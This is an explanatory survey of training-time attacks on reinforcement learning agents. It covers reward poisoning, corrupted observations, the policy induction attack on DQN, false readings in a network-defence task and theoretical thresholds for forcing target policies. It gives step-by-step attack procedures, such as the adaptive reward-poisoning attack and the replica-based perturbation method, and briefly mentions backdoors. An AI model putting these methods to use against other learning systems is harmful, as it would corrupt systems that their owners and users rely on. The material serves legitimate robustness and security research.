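# Training-time attacks on reinforcement learning agents: corrupted rewards and observations, and whether agents recover

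## What can an attacker change while an agent is learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and steer vehicles. The agent learns about its task only from its observations and rewards, so anyone who can alter these during training can alter how it behaves. The attacker might be a user who gives dishonest ratings to a system that learns from human feedback, or someone who transmits false GPS positions to a car. Researchers who study these training-time attacks want to know how little corruption is enough to spoil what an agent learns, and whether the agent regains its performance while the corruption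 continues or after it ends.

### How the agent learns

The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. In the Atari game Pong the state is the position and motion of the ball and paddles, the action moves a paddle, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

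R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Many methods work through the action value Q(s, a): the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the highest one in each state. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, estimates them from experience. After every step the agent corrects its old estimate:

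Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In Q-learning, the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the agent's current estimate, Q(s, a), moves towards the target. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the best next value is also 5, the reward is 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 5.95, and the estimate rises to 5.095. If an attacker changes the reward to −1, the target drops to 3.95 and the estimate falls to 4.895 instead of rising, which leaves it 0.2 lower than the true reward would have.

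A false reward spreads backwards through the agent's value estimates, from each state to the states that lead to it. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) point out in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward directly changes only the value of the state and action that led to it. Other values change later, when their targets include the changed value.

A table of values is enough for a small maze, but not for a video game, where almost every screen is new. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced the table with a neural network. Experiments on corrupted observations usually attack the resulting design, the deep Q-network (DQN). The standard DQN takes the last four frames as input, so that motion is visible, and estimates a value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate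 and target. Since all states share those weights, an update on one poisoned step also changes the estimated values of states the attacker never touched.

A DQN adds three further devices, and each of them affects how an attack plays out.

- **The replay buffer** stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), and the agent trains on random batches from it, because consecutive frames are too alike to make good training data. The buffer acts as a delay. When corruption begins, most of each batch is still clean; when it ends, poisoned transitions keep turning up until newer ones displace them.
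- **The target network** is a second copy of the network whose weights stay fixed between periodic updates. It supplies the value of s′ in the target and so damps oscillations.
- **ε-greedy exploration** means that the agent takes a random action with probability ε and its highest-valued action otherwise, with ε falling as training proceeds. If an agent has wrongly learned to avoid an action, these random tries may be its only chance to find out.

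A DQN also clips rewards to the range from −1 to +1, which limits the effect of any single false reward introduced before clipping.

Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy itself, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of actions that turned out worse. They measure this difference with the advantage, which is the observed return minus a learned estimate of the state's value. In A3C, the method of Mnih and colleagues, many copies of the agent play in parallel, and the variety of their experience stabilises training, as a replay buffer does in other methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which collects a batch with the current policy, makes several passes over it and then gathers fresh data. Its objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by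 more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in one round. Neither method keeps old transitions for later reuse, so a poisoned transition soon drops out of the training data, but it still affects the weights and the value estimate against which the agent judges later actions.

### Where an attacker can interfere

When an agent learns to play Pong, the game draws a frame from its true state, and the agent receives the frame and picks an action. The game carries out the action and returns a reward and a new frame. The agent stores this transition in its buffer, later samples it as part of a batch, computes a target and updates its weights. "The Faults in Our π*s" (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a survey of security in deep reinforcement learning, identifies points of attack throughout this process.

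**Observation.** An attacker positioned between the game and the agent can alter pixels without changing the true state or the score. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a formalism that suits this case, the partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the true state from the agent's observation of it. A corrupted frame affects two consecutive transitions. It first appears as the next state, s′, where it distorts the learning target, and then as the current state, s, where it links the outcome to a situation that never occurred. If each observation has an independent 20% chance of corruption, 36% of transitions contain at least one corrupted observation (1 − 0.8²).

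In reward poisoning, the attacker changes only the reward and leaves the states and action intact. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the poisoned transition as (s, a, r + Δ, s′), where Δ is the attacker's change to the reward. They argue that observation perturbation relies mainly on the sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in their input, whereas reward poisoning can work by steering the agent away from good actions, so that it samples them too rarely and mistakes a poor policy for the best one.

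**Executed action.** An attacker who takes over the actuator (the motor or control channel that carries out the agent's choice) can execute a different action while the buffer records the one the agent chose. The agent then attributes the result to the wrong action.

**Environment dynamics.** An attacker can also change where actions lead, for instance by moving obstacles on a road. Every entry in the buffer then accurately describes an altered world. In the Transferable Environment-dynamics Poisoning Attack, Wu and colleagues search for the smallest change in the transition probabilities that achieves the attacker's goal. They trained the attack against an agent whose workings they knew in full, then applied it to agents whose workings they did not know.

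**Stored data.** An attacker with access to the agent's replay buffer can insert invented transitions or edit real ones. The survey by Behzadan and Munir describes an attack by Han and colleagues in which the attacker waits until the agent has drawn a batch, finds the reward with the most influence on the training loss, and flips its sign. Such attacks depend on timing. Xu and colleagues object to an earlier design in which the attacker needs the whole batch before choosing what to change, because if the agent updates at every step, the attacker cannot go back and corrupt rewards that the agent has already used.

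Researchers define these categories differently. Wu and colleagues, for example, count changes to the reward function as a form of environment manipulation, whereas most work on reward poisoning treats rewards and dynamics separately.

### What the attacker knows, wants and can spend

A white-box attacker knows the agent's internal workings. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), the attacker knows the network's weights at every moment and uses them to compute perturbations with FGSM, which nudges each pixel slightly in the most disruptive direction. It cannot change the score, the exploration rate or the learning procedure. Black-box attackers lack this inside knowledge, but how much they do know varies widely. Xu and colleagues study one that knows only which states and actions are possible. It sees the current state, action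 and reward, but has too little memory or computing power to learn from what it has seen. The 2018 survey also applies the term to an attacker who knows the agent's reward function and training algorithm and lacks only its weights. That attacker trains a replica and computes perturbations on it, because an input that misleads one network often misleads another trained for the same task. White-box results are therefore best read as a worst case, and "black-box" results need to be checked for what the attacker knew before they are taken as evidence of a practical threat.

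Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to do general damage, which Xu and colleagues define as making the best policy the agent learns during training perform as badly as possible in the real environment. Others want the agent to learn a particular behaviour, called the target policy, instead of the intended one. Others want to plant a backdoor, so that the agent performs normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its observation. Monitoring the agent's score can reveal general damage but not a good backdoor, which leaves the ordinary score almost unchanged.

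Limits on the attack, its corruption budget, come in several forms. The attack probability p is the chance that the attacker corrupts any given step. C is the number of corrupted steps over the whole of training, and B is the largest change to the reward at any one step:

C = number of steps t with Δₜ ≠ 0, B = maxₜ |Δₜ|

For a random attack over T steps, C is about pT, so p = 0.2 over a million steps means about 200,000 corrupted steps. An attacker who chooses when to act can use the same C differently, for example by corrupting only the steps where the agent takes a good action. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues also cap the total change within an episode (one complete run of the task). For observations, the corresponding limit is the size of the perturbation. Behzadan and Munir set it at 0.004 in their 2017 experiments, roughly one brightness level out of 256 if pixel values run from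 0 to 1.

### Attacks during training and attacks afterwards

Much of the literature on adversarial attacks is about agents that have finished training. A test-time attack feeds misleading inputs to such an agent but doesn't change its weights, so the agent performs as well as before once the attack stops. A training-time attack changes the weights, and the resulting error remains after the corrupted data stops.

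The agent also gathers its own data, so once a false reward or frame has changed its policy, it visits different states and tries different actions. Its later experience then differs even on steps the attacker leaves alone. The survey by Behzadan and Munir notes that a shift in the data distribution therefore gives defenders much weaker evidence of poisoning than it does in ordinary supervised learning, where a model trains on a fixed set of labelled examples, because a reinforcement learning agent shifts its own data whenever it explores.

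### Three timelines and two kinds of recovery

An attack also has a shape in time. In the sketch below, each x is a corrupted step and each dot a clean one.

```
                      attack starts
                           |
Every step (p = 1)   ......xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
Some steps (p < 1)   ......x..x.x....xx..x...x.x..x
Attack that stops    ......xxxxxxxxxxxx............
```

The top line shows a contiguous attack, which corrupts every step from its start onward. The middle line shows a noncontiguous, or intermittent, attack, which corrupts only some steps, either at random or at chosen moments. The bottom line shows an attack that ends during training, after which the agent continues to train on clean data. Before it ends, this attack may corrupt every step or only some.

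When an attack starts also affects how damage and recovery can be measured. Behzadan and Munir launched their 2017 attacks when the agent's score was at or near its peak, so the score could drop and later return to that level. An agent attacked from its first step has no earlier performance to regain. Xu and colleagues measure damage by the best policy the agent reaches at any time in training, so an attack launched after the agent has mastered its task would count as harmless, however far the score then fell.

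Robustness means keeping performance while corruption is present. Theorists often measure it by regret, the total reward lost over training compared with always following the best policy. Recovery means regaining performance after it has fallen. Recovery under attack happens while the corruption continues, so it requires a policy that copes with corrupted data. Recovery after attack happens once the corruption has stopped and training continues on clean data. The agent must then undo the attack's effects on its weights, its replay buffer and its choice of which actions to try. Success at one kind of recovery does not guarantee success at the other. For example, an agent might never cope with corruption at every step but still relearn quickly once the data are clean.

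Authors use "recover" for more than one of these. In their 2017 paper, Behzadan and Munir define resilience as the ability to "recover from adversarial attacks", which could cover either kind, but the agents in their training curves regain their scores while the perturbations continue. In their survey a year later, they use "test-time resilience" for how well the same agents' finished policies perform on perturbed frames, which they had called robustness in the earlier paper. In the 2017 experiments, they also tested the attacked agents on clean frames after training. A high score on this test shows that a policy learned under corruption also works without it. The test does not measure recovery after an attack, because the agents do no further learning on clean data.

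## How do corrupted observations change what an agent learns?

A neural network can respond very differently to two images that look the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues discovered this in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input with small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Deep Q-networks that learn from game frames are also vulnerable to these inputs, so an attacker who alters the frames during training can change what the agent learns without altering its rewards.

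### Adversarial examples and FGSM

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A DQN that takes four frames of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so at ε = 0.004 the sum rises by about 113m. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically change by about 0.7m. This is why random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

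Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the perturbation η as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the correct answer and J the network's loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. (This ε is unrelated to the exploration rate in ε-greedy exploration.) This takes one backward pass through the network, so an attacker can repeat it at every step of a game. One network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, when ε was a quarter of the full brightness range.

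An agent has no correct answer y to compare its action with, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the action that the trained policy rates highest as correct. They attacked agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) on four Atari games. In many cases a perturbation of ε = 0.001, too small to survive saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image, cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. These agents had already finished training. If an agent is still learning, the same perturbation also enters the calculation that updates its weights.

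### How a false next state corrupts the learning target

An attacker who replaces the next state s′ with a false observation s̃′ leaves the reward alone but changes the second term of the learning target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The target shifts by

Δ = γ [ maxₐ′ Q(s̃′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

A false reward of size Δ would have the same effect on this update. In the earlier example the target was 5.95. If a false frame makes the best next value look like 3 instead of 5, the target drops to 3.97, almost as low as when the attacker changed the reward to −1. The agent lowers its estimate for the last action, even though the reward was true and the action led to a good state.

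Reward clipping does not protect against corrupted observations, because it does not limit the value of the next state, which at γ = 0.99 could in principle reach 100. An attacker who causes a large error in the network's value estimate for a frame can therefore shift the target further than any clipped reward could. The target is also easier to raise than to lower, because it uses the highest action value in the next state. The attacker can raise it by making one action look too good, but to lower it must make every action look worse than the best one really is.

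A corrupted frame can also harm the agent by leading it to pick a poor action. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separate this effect from corruption of the target. To prepare for an attacker who will appear only after training, their agents train by acting on perturbed observations but compute their targets from the true states. The perturbations then change which states an agent visits, but not how it values them. For ordinary Q-learning targets with γ below 1, the estimates still converge to the correct values for the clean task if the agent tries every action in every state often enough, but this is no longer guaranteed when the target contains a false next state s′.

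Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, work out what the agent learns from instead. Their attacker intercepts each transition and, with probability δ, replaces the next state with one drawn at random from the states that the action could have led to. The agent then learns as if the environment's transition probabilities were

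P̄(s′ | s, a) = (1 − δ) P(s′ | s, a) + δ / N

where N is the number of states the action can lead to. In their maze, a move succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. With δ = 0.5, the agent's data would suggest that it succeeds 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5). Q-learning still works as designed, but it finds the right values for a maze that doesn't exist.

The attacker in this study also changes rewards, and it looks for the least conspicuous combination of false rewards and false next states. Without interference, the agent would move right from its first square and avoid a set of penalty squares. Under attack, it learned to move down and go through them, and it valued the downward move 1.0 above the alternatives, the margin the attacker had set. When Li and colleagues made false next states count more heavily against the attacker, the attack relied more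 on false rewards. The two kinds of corruption can thus partly replace each other, as the formula for Δ suggests. But because the attacker used both, the experiment cannot show how much false next states alone would have changed what the agent learned.

Neural networks add a further problem. In *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) analyse the squared error that a DQN minimises. Its sensitivity to a change in the observation grows with the gap between target and estimate, and unbounded noise can make that gap arbitrarily large. For one common version of distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average, they derive a limit on this sensitivity that holds however strong the noise is. In their experiments on control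 tasks and Atari games, distributional agents also coped better than non-distributional ones with both random and adversarial noise during training.

### The policy induction attack

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, designed an attack that uses false next states to steer a DQN towards behaviour of the attacker's choice. The attacker can change any pixel, within a limit on the size of the perturbation, but cannot change the score. It knows the format of the agent's input, the reward function and roughly how often the target network updates, but not the network's architecture or weights. It must also be fast enough to alter each frame before the agent sees it. The attack runs as follows:

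1. Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains a DQN of its own on a reward that suits its purpose. This produces the adversarial policy.
2. The attacker sets up a replica of the victim's network with random weights.
3. At each step of the victim's training, the attacker intercepts the next frame and looks up which action the adversarial policy would take there.
4. It computes a small perturbation that makes the replica's target network rate that action highest.
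5. It shows the perturbed frame to the victim and trains the replica on the same transition, so that the replica keeps learning alongside the victim.

The attack works only if a perturbation computed on the replica also misleads the victim. When it does, the victim's training target uses the value of the action the attacker chose, and the victim tends to take that action next because it looks best on the perturbed frame. The victim takes the attacker's chosen actions more often as its random exploration declines over training. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent might defend itself by exploring more whenever its performance drops.

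They tested the attack on a version of Pong in which an ordinary DQN needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time against a simple computer opponent. First they drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from the agent's replay buffer at several points in training and perturbed them to try to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations as training went on. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which searches for the smallest set of inputs to change, succeeded every time. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected a second network. But that network had a similar architecture and had trained on the same stored experience, so a real attacker with a cruder replica might do worse.

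In the final experiment, the adversarial policy aimed to lose as many games as possible, and the attacker used JSMA to perturb every observation. The victim soon earned less reward than an unattacked agent and kept losing for the rest of the experiment. This shows that the attack can ruin training, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker can induce a policy of its choice, because an agent that had failed to learn Pong would also have lost. A target policy with a more distinctive goal, such as keeping the paddle in the top half of the screen, would have been a better test. The victim was also scored while playing on perturbed frames, so its scores reflect both the damage to what it had learned and the immediate effect of the perturbations on its actions. Behzadan and Munir's later 2017 experiments address this by testing agents on clean frames.

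### False readings in a computer network

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues tested false rewards and false observations on the same task in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018). Their agent defends an emulated network of 32 nodes and 48 links, run by a central controller that can reconfigure it. An intruder has taken over three nodes and is spreading towards a critical server. The agent sees 80 binary readings, which show whether each node is compromised and whether each link is on. At each step it can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server to one of a few locations, or do nothing. Its reward depends on whether the server is safe, how many nodes the server can still reach, how many nodes are compromised, the penalty for moving the server, and whether the action was valid.

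Han and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, one with A3C and the other with double DQN (DDQN), which selects the best next action with one network and estimates its value with another to avoid overestimates. The DDQN agent also used prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often. Without an attack, each agent learned to contain the intruder by isolating four nodes. The DDQN agent preserved 21 nodes and the A3C agent preserved 20.

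The first attack, described earlier, flipped the signs of rewards in training batches. Against the DDQN agent, it flipped between one and five rewards per batch and up to 5% of all rewards. This raised the training loss, as intended, and slowed learning, sometimes considerably, but the agent still learned the best actions.

This result is less surprising than it may look. If the flips had been spread evenly across all experiences, the average reward would have been 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r, and shrinking every reward by a tenth does not change which action is best. The attacker instead chose experiences that the agent already predicted poorly and made the error larger. It did not choose them to make a bad action look better than a good one.

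In the second attack, the attacker falsified two readings in every next state, reporting one healthy node as compromised and one compromised node as healthy. It tried each node in turn and picked the false readings that most reduced the agent's preference for the action the agent currently considered best. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

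An attacker who can falsify any node at any time would need access to much of the network, so Han and colleagues also tried more realistic versions:

- When the attacker could falsify only two fixed nodes in each direction, the attack was weaker. The agents still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without an attack.
- Attackers without access to the agent computed the false readings on substitute agents that they had trained themselves. This worked nearly as well, even when the substitute used the other algorithm.
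- An attacker who knew the best sequence of actions in advance, and steered the agent away from it, did more damage, especially to DDQN. Steering the agent towards a particular bad action was less effective.
- Attacks limited to the first three steps of each episode did less harm but still worked.

The last result is relevant to whether an intermittent attack can match a continuous one, but the three corrupted steps were unusually important. The agents' best response was to isolate four nodes, one at a time, so attacking the first three steps could cover most of the decisions that mattered. Corrupting three random steps might have had much less effect.

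Han and colleagues also tried a simple defence for the DDQN agent. Whenever the agent received a positive reward for an action it had not chosen at random, they increased that reward by 5%, capped at 1. They reasoned that early in an attack such actions are probably still good, so a small bonus would counteract the push away from them. The defence made training much less vulnerable to the version of the attack with fixed nodes. They call the result preliminary and had not yet tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

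These experiments show that an agent can withstand one attack and fail badly under another, and that two wrong readings out of 80 can be enough to cause failure. They don't prove that false observations are more dangerous than false rewards, because the attacks were not tested on equal terms. The reward attack altered at most 5% of experiences, while the main observation attack altered all of them. The observation attack also targeted the agent's choice of action directly, whereas the reward attack targeted only its training loss. The two may not even have been fully separate, because Han and colleagues write the tampered experience with a new reward as well as a false next state. That is plausible if the controller calculates the reward from the readings that the attacker falsified. A fair test would give both attackers the same number of steps to corrupt and the same goal.

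### Newer attacks and newer algorithms

These early results come from one simple game and one small network. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) extended training-time poisoning to deep policy-gradient agents, with an attacker that starts with no knowledge of the environment. A more recent attack on observations addresses another possibility left open by the early work, that a victim who knows how the attack works could undo it.

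Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, close that gap with randomness. In a problem with three states, for instance, the attacker picks one of the six possible ways to relabel the states and applies it to every observation throughout training. If the victim considers all six versions of the environment equally likely beforehand, its data do not help it tell which one is real. Even its best guess is wrong five times out of six. Lu and colleagues prove that

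regret ≥ g × Pₑ

where Pₑ is the chance that the best possible guess is wrong and g is the least the agent loses by following any policy other than the right one. The regret in this formula is the expected loss in value once the agent acts in the real environment. No defence can get below the bound, because the information the agent needs is missing from its data. In one small example with two possible environments, a victim that knew the attacker's strategy and planned the best compromise still lost about 44% of the value it could have had. Lu and colleagues also attacked a DQN that learned to balance a pole on a cart. They either added a fixed offset to its readings or left them unchanged, with equal probability, and kept to that choice throughout training.

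The attacks that the title calls "invincible" are proven so only under certain assumptions. The victim must be uncertain about its environment beforehand, each possible environment must require a different policy, and the agent must act on what it learned from corrupted data. An agent trained on relabelled states can learn a good policy for those labels, then perform badly when it encounters the true ones. If it could continue training with clean observations, it would receive the missing information, and the bound would no longer apply.

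Other recent papers use newer algorithms but study a different problem. *WMAttack* (2026) perturbs the observations of agents that rely on a learned model of their environment, but only after training, and its attacker cannot alter the training data. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) perturbs observations while agents train with PPO, but as a defence. It replaces a fraction of the observations in each batch with perturbed ones and penalises the policy for acting differently on the clean and perturbed versions of an observation. The penalty stays at zero early in training and then increases gradually. A poisoned agent gets neither the clean observations for comparison nor the gradual start, so the success of this defence does not show that PPO would withstand hostile perturbations during training.

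## How much reward corruption does it take to change the learned policy?

A false reward and a false next state both mislead a Q-learning agent by shifting its learning target. For false rewards, theorists can calculate how large the shifts must be to change the policy the agent finally learns, at least in problems small enough for a table of values. The required size depends mainly on the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Small false rewards cannot close a large gap, however long the attack lasts.

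### The limit on small false rewards

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that uses ordinary Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. After every step an attacker may add any amount between −Δ and +Δ to the reward. The attacker knows the environment and sees the agent's whole table of values. Even so, the agent's estimates eventually stay within a fixed distance of the true values Q*:

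Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

The proof compares the agent with two imaginary learners that go through the same states and actions. One receives the true reward plus Δ at every step, and the other receives the true reward minus Δ. All three start with the same Q-table. At each update, the agent's reward and its estimate of the next state's value both lie between those of the imaginary learners, so its estimates always stay between theirs. The imaginary learners' rewards are off by a constant amount, so the usual theory of Q-learning applies to them and their estimates converge. An extra Δ at every step adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ) to the value, which is 10Δ at γ = 0.9 and 100Δ at γ = 0.99.

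The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof holds for any pattern of corruption, including one that leaves most steps uncorrupted.

To make a worse action look best, the attacker has to close the gap between the two. At most, it can lower the better action's estimate by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other's by the same amount, which closes a gap of 2Δ/(1 − γ). If the smallest gap in any state is larger than this, the agent ends up with the optimal policy. Solving for Δ gives the threshold

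Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest action gap) / 2

With a smallest gap of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, Δ₁ is 0.1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.025. An attacker who changes every reward by up to 0.024 forever cannot stop this agent from eventually learning the optimal policy. With the same gap and γ = 0.99, Δ₁ drops to 0.0025 because false rewards add up over a longer horizon.

Above Δ₁ the guarantee no longer holds, but the agent may still do fairly well. Any wrong action it picks is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) worse than the best one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could protect an agent by choosing rewards that create large gaps. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps, but this helps only if the attacker's limit does not grow with the rewards.

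### Forcing a target policy

An attacker with a target policy must reverse the agent's preference in particular states. The hardest is the state where the attacker's chosen action is furthest below the best one. Call that difference G. Zhang and colleagues derive two thresholds from it:

Δ₂ = (1 − γ) × G / 2  Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × G / 2

Below Δ₂, the attacker cannot make the agent follow the whole target policy permanently, although it may keep the agent from settling on the optimal one. Above Δ₃, it can make the agent follow the target policy on all but a finite number of steps. The attack used to prove this raises the value of each target action by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers the value of the other actions by the same amount, and then computes the false rewards that would produce those values. The attacker divides by 1 + γ because changing one state's value also changes the learning targets of the states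 that lead to it, and cancelling that effect uses up part of the attacker's allowance.

Their running example is a chain of five states. The letters here are only labels:

```
            A    B    C    D    Goal
wall |      ←    →    →    →
```

Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1, so the optimal policy is always to move right. The target policy, shown by the arrows, differs only in state A, where the attacker wants the agent to keep moving left into the wall. At γ = 0.9, moving right from A is worth 0.3851. Moving left gives −0.1 and leaves the agent in A, so it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3851 = 0.2466. The difference, 0.1385, gives the first three thresholds in this table. Zhang and colleagues found the fourth by simulation.

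| Threshold | Value in the chain | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | 0.0069 | Below it, the agent ends up with the optimal policy |
| Δ₂ | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker cannot make the target policy last |
| Δ₃ | 0.132 | Above it, an attack planned in advance can force the target policy |
| Δ₄ | 1 | Above it, an attack that watches the agent can do so quickly |

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal because the gap in state A is also the smallest in the chain. The ratio of Δ₃ to Δ₂ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 here and would be 199 at γ = 0.99. For values between Δ₂ and Δ₃, the theory does not determine whether an attack can succeed. This range is wide partly because Δ₂ allows for an attacker who makes everything after one action look worse and everything after the other look better, which is hard to do when both actions lead to the same states.

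In the experiments, attacks also worked at Δ = 0.1, which is below Δ₃ but 14 times Δ₂. The thresholds that guarantee success are therefore higher than necessary. But each run lasted 100,000 steps, so the experiments cannot prove that the attacks would keep working indefinitely.

### Why it helps to watch the agent

The attack behind Δ₃ is non-adaptive. The attacker fixes a false reward for each state and action in advance and never looks at what the agent has learned. The agent learns from these rewards as it would in an ordinary environment, but it cannot learn to walk into the wall at A until it has visited A.

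In the chain that Zhang and colleagues analyze, the agent starts at D, next to the goal. Once it has learned to move right, it moves left only through random exploration, which with ε = 0.1 and two actions happens on one step in 20. By their equations, the agent takes an average of 8,040 steps to reach A, and each state added to the chain multiplies this by about 19. With Δ = 0.2, the agent's table disagreed with the target policy for an average of 9,430 steps. A non-adaptive attack need not be this slow where random exploration soon reaches every state.

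An adaptive attacker bases each false reward on the agent's current table. This alone would not solve the problem, because an agent that never visits A still learns nothing there. The fast adaptive attack therefore leads the agent to the states that matter:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start and begins with the farthest.
2. It alters rewards so that the shortest route to that state looks best to the agent.
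3. When the agent arrives, the attacker alters rewards there until the target action has the highest value.
4. It moves on to the next target state and keeps the lessons already taught in place.

The order matters. If the attacker first taught the agent to move right from B, it could no longer lead it to A.

At each step the attacker calculates what the agent's estimate would be after an update on the true reward, then adds just enough reward to put the target action ahead. If that action would otherwise be 0.3 behind its rival, the attacker must add slightly more than 0.33 at the experiments' learning rate of 0.9, but more than 3 at a learning rate of 0.1. The fast attack therefore needs either a large Δ or an agent with a high learning rate.

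If Δ is large enough, the expected number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + (|A|/(1 − ε)) × (|A|/ε)ᵏ × D

where k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the longest possible episode. D is the longest expected journey between any two states when the agent takes the best route apart from its random moves. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. The total is polynomial in the number of states, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of it, only under certain conditions. The number of target states may grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, and both H and D must themselves stay polynomial. Grid worlds with episodes of moderate length meet the conditions on H and D.

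In the five-state chain, the fast adaptive attack with Δ = 1 needed an average of 30.4 steps, compared with 9,430 for the non-adaptive attack. But the adaptive attacker could change each reward five times as much, so this comparison exaggerates the advantage of adapting. In a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues gave all attackers Δ = 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states. The number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially with chain length for the best non-adaptive attack they found, and in proportion to chain length for the adaptive attacks.

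They also used deep reinforcement learning to search for better attacks. The search cut the number of steps from 30.4 to 13 when it started from the fast attack. Without that starting point, it did not teach the agent all the target actions in any of four tests. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones, so watching the agent helps only an attacker who can also make large changes.

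### Attacks that become cheaper over time

The attack behind Δ₃ keeps changing rewards even after the agent has adopted the target policy. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) reduce these later changes by lowering the rewards only for actions outside the target policy. An agent that learns well tries these now inferior actions less and less often, so the attacker has less and less to change. The sum of all changes to the rewards therefore grows more slowly than training time (sublinearly), and the average change per step falls towards zero.

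For agents that maximise their average reward per step, the necessary reduction is

reduction = (gain from deviating + safety margin) / (share of time spent in that state)

If deviating in one state would raise the agent's average reward by 0.02, the margin is 0.01, and the deviating agent would spend a tenth of its time in that state, the attacker must lower the reward for the deviating action by (0.02 + 0.01) / 0.1 = 0.3. To calculate this, the attacker needs to know the environment but not the agent's algorithm.

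The same approach can also work when the attacker alters the environment's dynamics instead of its rewards. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state, and an attacker might find them easier to manipulate than the reward. The attacker leaves the results of target actions unchanged and makes other actions lead more often to the state with the worst prospects. This attack is not always possible. If every state and action gave the same reward, for example, no change in the dynamics could make one policy better than another. A reward attack can always succeed if the attacker may change rewards by any amount.

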